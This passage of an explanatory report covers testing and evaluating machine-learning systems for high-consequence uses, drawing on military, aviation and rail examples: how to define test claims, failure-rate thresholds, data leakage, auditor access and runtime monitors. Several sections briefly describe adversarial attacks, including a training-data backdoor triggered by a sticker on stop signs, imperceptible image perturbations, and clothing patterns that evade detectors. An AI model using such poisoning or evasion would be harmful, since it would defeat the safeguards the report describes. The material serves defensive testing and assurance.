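# Testing and Evaluating AI for High-Consequence Uses, and the Uncertainty That Remains

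## Why testing leaves so much unknown about high-consequence AI

Testing a system means running it to collect evidence about it, and evaluating it means judging from that evidence whether it is fit for its use. Engineers have done this for aircraft, reactors and conventional software for decades, but their methods are poorly suited to machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. A high-consequence application is a use in which one failure can cause death, major damage or some other irreversible loss. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) write in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that the lack of test procedures for such applications "represents a significant source of uncertainty and risk". They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and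 have medicine, critical infrastructure and warfare in mind.

Smith and colleagues claim both that the system may fail and that whoever must approve it cannot tell how likely failure is. Suppose a commander can choose between two target-recognition systems. The first errs once in 10,000 uses, a rate supported by years of records. The second might err once in a million uses or once in a hundred, and there is no evidence to narrow the range. The second may well be better, but the commander has almost no basis for planning around its errors. The commander can plan around the first system's known error rate by adding a human check or keeping the system away from crowded areas. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science, defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe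 it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society will tolerate, so judging its safety requires some estimate of how often harm occurs.

### Developmental and operational testing

Much of the writing on this problem comes from the military, which divides testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they are still building the system, and check the components, and later the assembled system, against the specification. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible, and independent evaluators judge whether it does its job. A radar might meet every requirement for range and resolution but fail its operational test because tired operators misread the display.

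Developmental and operational testing of aircraft traditionally do not overlap, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. If it passes, it moves to operational testing, and a failure there sends it back to the first phase. Cody (2023), in *OT&E Takeaways on Credentialing Machine Learning*, identifies "adequacy" as the key word in the US law governing this process. The law requires the Pentagon's director of operational test to approve in writing the adequacy of the test plans, and afterwards to judge whether the testing was adequate and whether the tested items are effective and suitable. Seventy years of flight testing have given "adequate" a working meaning for aircraft, but testers of learned models had no comparable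 history to draw on.

### What a learned model lacks

Testers can read hand-written software to decide what to test. Suppose a cockpit warning follows the rule "if altitude is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, sound the alarm". A tester can find that line, see where the behaviour has to change, and try 499, 500 and 501 feet with the gear up and with it down. Those six runs are good evidence about every other altitude too, because the code sends 600 feet and 30,000 feet down the same branch.

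A model that recognises armoured vehicles in photographs has no such line. Its developers collect labelled images and choose a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They then run an algorithm that changes the parameters step by step to lower the "loss", a measure of the model's errors on the training images. The resulting parameters are the program, but no engineer chose them individually, and nobody can tell what most of them do by inspecting them.

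In conventional design, each component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component has a set of training examples instead, according to the National Academies report on safety-critical systems. The examples specify what the model should do with those inputs but not with inputs that fall between or beyond them, and a model with zero loss on its training images can still err on the next one. (Mathematicians have proved bounds on such errors, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real deployments violate.) The problem also affects later stages of development. Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) describes software engineers who have to integrate a finished model into a larger system without test data or a specification from which to write test cases.

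### Five reasons why comprehensive testing fails

Comprehensive testing has traditionally meant choosing test points well enough that the results also cover the inputs in between, without trying every input. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, gives five reasons why this is no longer feasible for many AI components.

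The first reason is that AI models can produce unpredictable output. According to the National Academies study for the Air Force, deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways that nobody anticipated. The study's example is an image model that mislabels an object of a kind missing from its training set. The same mistake in a system that informs targeting could kill someone. Such errors occur at irregular intervals and vary in size, so the mean time between failures, the usual reliability measure for hardware, describes them poorly.

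Learned models can also be very sensitive to small changes in input. Researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph of a school bus, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, labelled the result an ostrich. Passing a test on one image is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle nearly identical images correctly. A failure in the field may also be impossible to repeat, because testers cannot recreate the light, dust and camera angle precisely enough to produce an identical image.

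The third reason is that AI models are complex and opaque. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a large language model may have billions. An inspector who reads the code of the cockpit alarm will notice if the programmer forgot the landing gear, but nobody can read through the parameters of a deep neural network and notice that its developers forgot to account for snow.

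The fourth reason is high dimensionality. Ten conditions such as light, range and weather, at five settings each, make 5^10 or about 9.8 million combinations, and that counts only the conditions a tester thought to name. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. In a space that large, every picture is far from every other, which makes it hard even to define what it means for the training data to "cover" a given input, as the National Academies report on safety-critical systems points out.

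Finally, behaviour depends on the training data in complicated ways. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 attack on a road-sign recogniser. The attackers altered the training data so that the model would read a stop sign as a different sign, such as a speed limit, whenever a particular sticker was on it. A test set without stickers would not reveal the problem. Problems can also arise without an attack, as when a vehicle recogniser becomes outdated because manufacturers bring out new vehicles.

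The Department of Defense adds that developers change these systems quickly, so that evidence about last month's version may not hold for this month's.

All this undercuts one particular step in the tester's reasoning. The classical method, design of experiments, selects a modest set of conditions, measures performance at each and fills in the rest by interpolation, which requires smooth behaviour. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a sensor detects a target at range $x$, and suppose that $p$ changes by at most $L$ per kilometre. A measurement at $x_0$ then limits the value at every range nearby:

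$$|p(x) - p(x_0)| \le L\,|x - x_0|$$

With $L = 0.02$ and a test at every kilometre, every untested range is within half a kilometre of a tested one, so its detection probability can differ from the tested one by at most 0.01, ignoring measurement error. Physics and experience provide a believable $L$ for a conventional sensor, but for many learned models nobody can supply one, or the true value is so large that the limit is useless. The Department of Defense warns that design of experiments therefore tends to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss the worst cases, which may lie between the test points.

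Aircraft behaviour also changes abruptly, for instance near the speed of sound, but test pilots can use physics to predict where. In most cases, no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly, and the conditions in which it performs badly may be scattered throughout its operating range instead of lying at the edges. The Department of Defense accepts that conventional methods can still measure average performance, and it advises characterising average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

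### Looking for weaknesses beyond the requirements

Smith and colleagues respond to these difficulties with a procedure borrowed from red teaming, in which a group of specialists plays the attacker. In a talk the same year, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, Smith (2023) explained that testing compares a system with its requirements, while a red-team assessment looks for vulnerabilities and their effects even in a system that meets every requirement. For a learned component, this means examining its performance on real-world data and its exposure to attack, not just its score on a validation data set.

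The Sandia procedure examines the model as a part of a larger system, along three axes:

- **Cyber vulnerabilities.** A learned model sits among stored files, software libraries and data feeds. An intruder can swap the saved model for another, or edit the configuration file that sets the threshold for action, without any knowledge of machine learning.
- **Performance gaps.** Assessors ask whether the component works as intended, whether it is robust enough for deployment, whether anyone has understood and documented its limits, and whether the developers followed good practice.
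- **Adversarial machine learning.** These attacks exploit the learning itself. An attacker may craft inputs that evade the model (one research team printed a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a person detector), poison the training data, extract the model or its data through repeated queries, or turn the model to a malicious use.

The assessors should be independent of the development team, so that an unwelcome finding does not end their careers. Their final report has to record what they could not assess because they lacked access, and what risk follows from each omission. Lack of access is serious when it affects training and evaluation data, which the procedure ranks as critical. Recording these omissions takes little effort, and it tells the decision maker which properties were not tested, which a list of passed tests would hide.

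### Is this just software testing made harder?

Conventional programs also have more possible inputs than anyone can try. They can fail abruptly, and some of their bugs stay hidden for years.

The reply is correct for one class of AI. The Department of Defense separately treats "procedural" AI, which follows rules that people wrote, as in expert systems and conventional grammar checkers. Testers can treat it as "just software" and use standard methods. The reply also holds for much of what surrounds a learned model. Sandia's first axis is mostly ordinary computer security, and mean time between failures was a poor measure for software long before machine learning.

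Most of the safeguards engineers use against software faults presuppose a written statement of what each part should do, so the National Academies report on safety-critical systems concludes that they are not generally compatible with learned components. Faults are also harder to repair safely in these components. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can trace which other functions use it, whereas a developer who retrains a model may shift every parameter, including those behind behaviour that passed its tests. Cody argues that "AI/ML is more than software" and stresses that the properties of a model and of the system around it depend on each other. A good score for the model alone therefore transfers poorly to the whole system. The Department of Defense sees no special problem with this transfer for rule-based AI.

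The chapter *Safety* in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and building a safe system around it. Engineers have long done this with valves and sensors. But the approach depends on knowing how the component fails, and engineers know how valves fail from a mature body of test data.

### Four ways to manage doubt

No amount of testing removes all doubt about a complex system, whether or not it uses machine learning, so it matters whether someone has dealt with the doubt that remains. Unmanaged uncertainty is doubt about a system's behaviour that nobody has reduced, bounded, guarded against or knowingly accepted.

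Testing can reduce uncertainty. If a drone's vision model has no track record over snow, its owners can test it there. How much this helps depends on the source of the uncertainty. Smith and colleagues distinguish model uncertainty (the model approximates the true relationship imperfectly), data uncertainty (noise from the sensors) and distributional uncertainty (a mismatch between the training data and the data in use). Test flights over snow can reduce distributional uncertainty, but they can only measure sensor noise, not reduce it.

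Statistics can bound an AI system's failure rate. A series of trials might show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000 under stated conditions. The 95 percent describes the procedure, which gives a correct bound 95 times in 100. The bound does not apply to conditions outside the trials, and it is little help in estimating how often the system would fail against an adversary, who searches for inputs that cause failure rather than drawing them at random.

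Designers can guard against an AI model's errors, and for the most demanding uses they have little choice. The National Academies report on safety-critical systems compares a leading image classifier's 97.0 percent accuracy, reported in a 2019 paper, with a common requirement of at most one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate of 0.03 is thirty million times too high. The comparison is loose, because mislabeling one photograph is not yet a system failure and newer classifiers may do better, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. One safeguard is to add radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) that work when the camera fails.

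Another approach is runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense describes. Designers run the learned model in parallel with a less capable but more dependable one. A monitoring module continuously checks whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. When the checks fail, the module hands control to the simpler model. This shifts part of the uncertainty to the safeguard itself, because testers now have to show that the monitor recognises dangerous moments, that the switch happens in time and that the backup can do the job.

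The remaining option is to accept the doubt knowingly. People do this all the time, and how much doubt they tolerate depends on the purpose. The Wright brothers flew at a risk that no airline passenger would take today, and the same aircraft may have to meet one standard in commercial service and another in war. One example in AI is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video and which was its first programme to field machine learning at scale. According to the National Academies study for the Air Force, Maven had no department-wide playbook for AI testing and no formal requirements for model performance. Its team tested each vendor's model on data withheld from the vendor and translated the results into terms that operators could use. Acceptance then depended mainly on the team and the users agreeing that the model had performed adequately under operational conditions.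 The users knew a fair amount about what they were accepting, but without a formal requirement nobody could say by how much a model had passed.

Doubt becomes unmanaged when a system enters service before any of these things has happened. In October 2023, the Pentagon's operational test office warned in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) that the armed services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests of what those systems can and cannot do.

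### The gaps named in 2023

In 2023, the Sandia researchers, the National Academies committee for the Air Force, and the operational test office each listed what testers lacked. An Air Force speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this", and the committee concluded that the service would be unable to incorporate AI successfully without significant improvements in testing. In the table, a dash marks a subject that a group did not list as a gap.

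| Gap | Smith and colleagues (Sandia) | National Academies (Air Force study) | Alexander (operational test office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test adequacy | – | How much testing is enough, and where, how and when to do it | A definition of adequacy for AI-enabled systems |
| Change | Predicting how an environment may change and how a model handles novel inputs | No clear line between developmental and operational phases; how to assess whether models adapt to new missions | Test requirements for systems built to change, potentially in real time |
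| Metrics | – | How to evaluate users' trust and whether evidence justifies it | New measures of ethical, responsible and accountable performance |
| Adversarial attack | Defences, which have had limited success | How to assess susceptibility to attack; no AI-specific red teams | Cyber testing and requirements for AI red teams |
| Uncertainty quantification | Open research area | – | – |
| Explainability | Open research area | How to account for the black-box nature of models | – |
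| Official guidance | – | No formal AI test guidance for the whole department | Policies and standards still to develop |

The agreement between the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because an official of the operational test office briefed the Air Force committee and supplied many of its questions. Sandia's list comes from people who build and attack models, and it focuses more on what can be known about a model at all. The test office has to sign off on plans, and the first item on its list is when testing may stop. Only the Sandia list includes uncertainty quantification, the attempt to measure reliably how uncertain a model's outputs are, as a gap. Yet the test office's question depends partly on it, because an official who cannot measure the remaining doubt has no principled way to decide when testing is adequate.

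## Stating what the test must show

Nobody can judge whether testing is adequate without knowing what it has to show. The claim being tested must be one that a test result could contradict, so it has to specify the operating conditions, the harmful event, the tolerable failure rate, the confidence level and the subgroups in which the system must pass separately. "The system is safe enough" is inadequate because no test result could contradict it.

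Take an invented example: a driverless train with a learned detector that looks for people on the track. The rail company writes down this claim:

> The detector misses at most 1 person on the track in 10,000 encounters on our own lines, by day and by night, at up to 80 km/h. The test must show this with 95 percent confidence, separately for adults, children, people lying down and encounters in the dark.

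The fleet meets about 500 people on the track each year, so the limit allows an average of 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 misses a year, or one every 20 years. If the true miss rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one miss is 5 percent in the first year and 63 percent within 20 years. A fleet with ten times as many encounters would average one miss every two years with the same detector.

### What each part of the claim does

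Operating conditions are useful only if the train can detect when it has left them. The National Academies report on safety-critical systems describes a monitor that might check position by satellite and detect fog with a camera. If the monitor relies on a learned component, it will make errors too. "Below 80 km/h on our own lines" is therefore a better boundary than "in light fog at most", because a train can measure its speed and position far more reliably than it can classify the weather.

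The harmful event also needs a definition. A train that travels at 80 km/h and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop, so a detector that reports a person at 50 metres has failed for all practical purposes, and the claim should count this as a miss. Someone who steps out 30 metres ahead belongs in a separate count, because no detector could stop the train in time. (The unit is harder to choose for an AI agent, which can go wrong at any of many steps in a task.)

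The confidence level determines who carries the burden of proof. A test can support the claim, refute it or leave it undecided, and under the claim as written, an undecided result counts as a failure. A thousand encounters without a miss would leave the claim undecided, because a detector with a miss rate far above the limit could easily produce the same result. The Department of Defense wants requirements that are testable in principle and that also permit a viable test programme. The second condition is harder to meet here, because showing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of encounters.

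Subgroups matter because a detector can meet the limit on average and still be dangerous for one group. Suppose 5 percent of the people on the track are lying down, and the detector misses 1 in 500 of them but never misses anyone else. Its overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which is exactly the limit, but it misses people lying down at 20 times the permitted rate. Requiring every subgroup to pass does not make wrongful approval more likely, because a group whose true miss rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The rule does make a good detector more likely to fail, because it must pass several tests and could fail any of them by chance.

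### From the train to the single image

The claim concerns encounters, but developers usually train and score a vision model on single images. Suppose the train takes ten images of a person while it can still stop, and its software reports a person if the model finds one in at least six of them. Five missed images then make a missed person. If the model misses each image with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability of missing the person is

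$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

For $q = 0.05$ this gives about 0.00006, which is within the limit. A model that misses one image in 20 could therefore be part of a detector that misses fewer than one person in 10,000. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contains a similar derivation for a learned sign detector. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures behind it, to set the maximum probability that the detector fails to confirm a sign. That maximum determines the performance that the underlying model must reach.

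In the train example, the whole gain comes from assuming that misses are independent. The detector may miss a person lying in deep shadow in all ten images for the same reason. If misses always occurred together like this, the detector would miss one person in 20, which is 500 times the limit. The developers can use the image requirement as a design target, but the test still has to count encounters.

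### Failure rates tied to severity

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but some fields have established ways of setting such limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, links the allowed probability of a failure condition to its severity:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Allowed probability per flight hour |
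|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 10^-9 or less |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of such accidents. That left 10^-7 for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to prove that the total stayed below this was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

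$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The number is thus one share of a risk budget, and it is based on round-number guesses. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed to meet both it and fail-safe design rules have had an acceptable safety record.

Industrial control systems follow IEC 61508, an international standard with four safety integrity levels. Analysts estimate the risk without the safeguard, compare it with the tolerable risk, and choose the level from the gap. Each further tenfold reduction in risk required raises the level by one. For safeguards that must act more than once a year, level 1 allows between 10^-6 and 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 between 10^-9 and 10^-8. For safeguards that must act more rarely, level 1 allows between 0.01 and 0.1 failures per use, and level 4 between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The standard also sets requirements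 for the development process, so meeting the failure limit is not sufficient.

The train detector can look more or less safe depending on the unit. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 per encounter is on the border between levels 3 and 4 on the per-use scale. But if 50 trains share the 500 encounters, each train meets ten people a year, so the hourly scale applies. The limit allows 0.05 misses a year across the fleet's 200,000 operating hours, or 2.5 × 10^-7 per hour, which is only level 2.

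Failure rates per image make a system look even better. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that fails once in 10^8 images. With a camera that takes ten images a second, that is about one failure every 2,800 hours.

### Absolute rates, comparisons and hard limits

The train's limit is an absolute rate. Anyone can convert it into misses per year and argue about whether that is acceptable, and it stays the same when the alternative gets better or worse. But an absolute rate can exclude a system that would save lives. If human drivers missed 1 person in 1,000, a detector that missed 1 in 5,000 would still fail, even though it would prevent four fifths of those misses.

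Comparing the system with the current driver or machine avoids this problem. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) argues for using drivers as the yardstick and gives typical distances at which they detect obstacles: 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket, 240 metres for a person without one, and less than 60 metres for either at night. Matching the driver is therefore a demanding standard by day but a very weak one at night, when a train braking from 80 km/h with 60 metres to go would still hit the person at about 70 km/h. Even a detector with twice the driver's range at night might still save hardly anyone.

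The comparison also depends on the measure. Detection distance does not work for obstacles that appear suddenly, where reaction time is more suitable. The tester now also has to estimate both the driver's performance and the detector's, and both estimates are uncertain.

A hard limit rules out an outcome or a design altogether. In addition to the limit of 10^-9, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it almost never accepts the argument that a single failure is too improbable to matter. Hard limits work well for properties that engineers can check in the design, for example by disconnecting a camera to see whether the train stops. "The detector never misses a child" is a poor hard limit for a learned model because no number of successes could prove it, although a single miss would disprove it.

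The three kinds of threshold work best together. The rail company could keep its absolute limit on the miss rate, require the detector to do no worse than a driver in any subgroup, and forbid any design in which one failed part leaves the train moving without detection. The comparison would rule out a detector that meets the absolute limit but is worse than the driver it replaces, and the design rule would not depend on an estimate of a small probability.

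### Why the more accurate model can be more dangerous

Developers often compare models by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Accuracy counts every error as equally bad. Suppose that in one year the trains meet 500 people on the track and pass a million clear scenes, and that each missed person counts as a loss of 10,000 units and each needless emergency stop as a loss of 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
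|---|---|---|
| People missed per year | 0.05 | 5 |
| Needless stops per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| Loss from misses | 500 | 50,000 |
| Loss from needless stops | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total loss | 1,500 | 50,100 |

Model B makes about a tenth as many errors as Model A but misses 100 times as many people. Clear scenes are so common that they dominate the accuracy score. The weight of 10,000 is debatable, but Model A still ranks higher as long as one missed person counts for more than about 180 needless stops.

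False alarms still need a separate limit. A detector that reported a person in every image would never miss anyone, so it would satisfy the company's claim, but the trains could not run. *Beyond object identification* (2024) makes a similar point about real railways, where emergency braking for every potential obstacle would make operation completely inefficient. The system also has to judge whether a person near the track is at risk.

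### Choosing tests by risk

Even a precise claim does not settle which tests to run first when time and money are short. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, Virginia Tech, 2025) proposes listing the risks and then choosing the test methods and metrics that reduce them. Testers look for risks in the phase of the AI lifecycle, the problem domain, the learning algorithm, and the interactions between the AI and everything around it. For the train, they might find mislabelled training images, a lack of images of people lying down, a network that is sensitive to small changes in the picture, and a delay between detector and brake.

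Lanus and colleagues also distinguish levels of testing. The train's brakes and wheels need the same tests as before, the detector needs tests suited to learned components, and the assembled train needs tests of how the parts work together. The schedule depends on how often the system changes. If the company retrains the detector every month but tests it once a year, up to 11 versions can run untested. The framework is a sensible way to organise the work, but Lanus and colleagues presented it as a recommendation and gave no results showing that testers who use it find more failures.

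In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of a more general method for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method begins with an organisation's objectives, according to Marks (2026) in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The organisation then decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and interprets the results for the decision at hand. In the draft's terms, "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The rail company might use staged night runs with dummies as an event and scoring software as a tool to collect data on a block such as detection in the dark.

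NIST does not prescribe a standard set of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this and highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. If developers tune the train detector to a published set of test images, its score may rise without it working any better on the track. In high-consequence uses, though, this flexibility also carries a risk, because an organisation that sets its own objectives can leave out a danger that falls on other people. For example, a company mainly concerned with punctuality might measure needless stops thoroughly but barely measure misses. Starting from a list of risks, as in TRAITES, helps guard against such omissions.

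### Hazards that nobody listed

All these methods seem to require someone to name the hazards in advance, but nobody can name them all for a learned system in a changing environment. The National Academies report on safety-critical systems calls such environments "open worlds", where a system encounters new kinds of objects even inside its intended operating conditions.

This objection applies less to a claim about a rate than to a checklist. The company counts missed people whatever the cause, so it counts someone missed because of an unusual costume even if no engineer thought of costumes. This only works for causes common enough to turn up in the test. It also only works for the kind of harm the claim covers, so a detector that spots everyone would pass even if its software occasionally froze the door controls.

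Aviation faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions instead of the assumed 100, each at its limit of 10^-9 per hour, their combined rate would be one in a million hours, the entire accident rate from which the Concorde calculation began. For some cabin safety equipment used in evacuations, the FAA has abandoned probabilities because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

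The rail company could do something similar and have the train brake for any large object on the track, whether or not the model recognises it. Lidar can detect an object without identifying it. This approach covers many unlisted hazards but causes more needless stops. The alternative is to have the model flag unfamiliar objects, but the National Academies report warns that novelty detection is never perfect. A network trained to tell known classes apart may not represent the feature that makes a new object different.

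Some hazards will still become apparent only in service. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 as sufficient when relevant experience indicates the failure can occur. Under the same rule, the rail company would have to re-examine its claim after a single miss of a kind nobody had foreseen, even if total misses were still within the limit.

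## Getting access and representative test data

The rail company can write its claim alone, but it needs material that others own to test it. The detector's supplier holds the trained model, the training images and the record of how its engineers chose the settings. The most useful test data would be pictures of people on the company's own lines at night, which may not exist yet.

### What each part of an assessment needs

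Smith and colleagues list 14 resources and rate how much each of the three parts of their Sandia procedure depends on them. A resource is "critical" to a part if testers cannot complete that part satisfactorily without it. Seven resources are critical to at least one part:

| Resource | Cyber vulnerabilities | Model performance | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
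| Developer's evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Source code for the learning | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Other system components | Critical | Low | Low |
| Operating environment | Critical | Low | Low |
| Deployed model | Critical | High | High |

The other seven, including documentation, data storage and end users, rank lower. The operating environment's low rating for model performance is odd, because a detector's miss rate depends heavily on how dark and foggy the line is, and Smith and colleagues themselves recommend independent data from the place of deployment.

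Testers who lack a critical resource can still learn something. Without the training data, the rail company can stage its own encounters and measure a miss rate that is valid for the conditions it sampled. But it cannot check whether its scenes duplicate training images, whether someone poisoned the data, or which conditions were scarce in training and deserve extra tests. If the supplier withholds its evaluation data, the company can collect its own but cannot verify the supplier's published score. Without the source code, it can score the model but cannot repeat the training or see how the engineers set the alarm threshold.

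A company that can only send images to the model and read its answers can measure error rates, but if it finds no hostile inputs, that is only weak evidence that none exist. If the company has the model but not the train, it can run the model on test images on a workstation. However, the supplier may later compress the model to fit the train's smaller computer, and compression can change the model's answers. Smith and colleagues allow proxies in such cases, such as a software container that imitates the deployed machine. Results from a proxy apply to the real system only to the extent that the proxy matches it.

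### Is it enough to query the model?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and lets auditors retrain it. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

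One argument for white-box access is that it makes the search for inputs that fool a model more efficient. An attacker can guide this search with the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each input number. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 input numbers. With white-box access, an attacker gets the gradient for all of them from one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. With queries alone, the obvious method is to change one number at a time, which takes 30,001 queries for each step of the search. Some methods need fewer queries but give a less accurate estimate of the gradient.

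However many queries they make, auditors who can only query a system cannot study the model separately from a filter that blocks some of its outputs, or retrain it to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Developers mainly fear leaks. Anyone who copies the parameters has the product, and training data may contain private records. Google also argued in 2021, while lobbying the European Union, that checking inputs and outputs would always verify performance better than access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They propose letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's computers through an interface that prevents copying, or work in secure rooms. In both cases, the auditors would have legal duties like those of auditors in other industries.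 Black-box access can also lead to leaks through extraction attacks, which Sandia's assessors look for.

Google's claim is roughly right for estimating how often the detector misses people in ordinary service. The company needs a large random sample of encounters for that, and nobody can calculate the failure rate from the parameters alone. The case for deeper access rests on failures that such a sample is unlikely to contain, such as those caused by a hidden trigger planted in the training data. Those failures matter in a high-consequence use, so black-box testing is insufficient there even when it gives an accurate average failure rate.

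As of early 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading AI models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. A large buyer can demand more. In Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024) tells its test organisations to help write contracts that secure the training and validation data, the trained parameters and the training settings.

### The Pentagon's four datasets

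The same manual divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model's parameters to the training set. They use the validation set, drawn from the same population, to follow the model's progress and choose settings such as the size of the network. The test set measures the finished model, and developers and testers share it so that they evaluate the model consistently. The independent test set shares no instance with the other three, and the testers never show it to the developers. It has to represent real operations, and it should include erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data. (The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.)

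Any set the developers can see will influence the model, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true error rate of 5 percent, and scores each on the same 1,000 test images. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best of 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations better than the true rate. The supplier picks that version and reports an error rate of 3.7 percent. Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but many teams try far more than 20.

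The independent test set protects against this only while it stays secret. If the testers return the failed images after every round, the supplier can train on them. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about the set each time. DoD wants the independent set to grow over time, which helps if the added data are fresh.

Requiring "no common instance" also does not fully separate the training data from the test data. The train's camera takes ten images a second, and two consecutive frames of the same person count as different instances. A model that has memorised one will probably recognise the other. The testers should therefore split the data by whole journeys, and preferably by whole stretches of line.

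### How scores become too good

The consecutive frames are an example of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model. Testers can look for it by searching the training and test sets for near-duplicates, but only if they have access to the training data. Leakage can also come from an input that would be unavailable or useless when the decision has to be made. If the camera software records the driver's braking in the image file, a model may learn to use it to "detect" people whom the driver has already seen. To catch this, testers list every input, check when each becomes available, and measure how far the score falls without the suspicious ones.

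Testers can detect the effect of reusing a test set by testing the model on new data collected in the same way. In the example of the 20 versions, the winner's error rate would rise back to about 5 percent on new images. A log of how often the supplier scored models on the old set would indicate how much the error rate is likely to rise.

Wrong labels are harder to spot because they can make a score look better or worse than it should. If one label in 100 is wrong, a perfect detector appears to err in 1 percent of cases, which is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. A score looks too good when the model and the labels share a mistake. For example, people who label images may overlook someone lying in deep shadow, and a detector that overlooks the same person then counts as correct. Testers often recheck only the cases where the model and label disagree, which can never reveal a shared mistake.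 They need a second, independent source of labels for a random sample that includes cases where the model and label agree.

Finally, developers often divide their data at random. This puts images from every month into both the training and the test set, so the test measures how the model performs in periods it has already seen, but in service it will process images from later periods. Testers can divide the data again by date, train the model on the earlier part, test it on the later part, and compare the score with the one from the random split. Smith and colleagues want reviewers to check for the same bias across places. For the train, that means testing on railway lines that do not appear in the training images.

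### NIST's tests with withheld data

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps test data away from developers altogether. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two kinds of participant. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run on it. Participation is voluntary, and NIST publishes the scores with the submitters' names. It started with three tests and a single, unnamed example model, whose scores appear in NIST's *AITE Test Results*:

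| Domain | Task | Trials | Example model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum devices | Judge from a measurement image whether a device shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 |
| Genomics | Judge from an image whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 |
| Public safety | Judge from three video frames whether an emergency is taking place | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 |

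The genomics score is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5.

The public-safety test comes closest to a high-consequence use, and its scoring shows how much a number depends on its purpose. In the test's specification, NIST (2026) sets the cost of a missed event at 1 and of a false alarm at 20, and assumes that an event is under way in 1 percent of cases. The score then works out as

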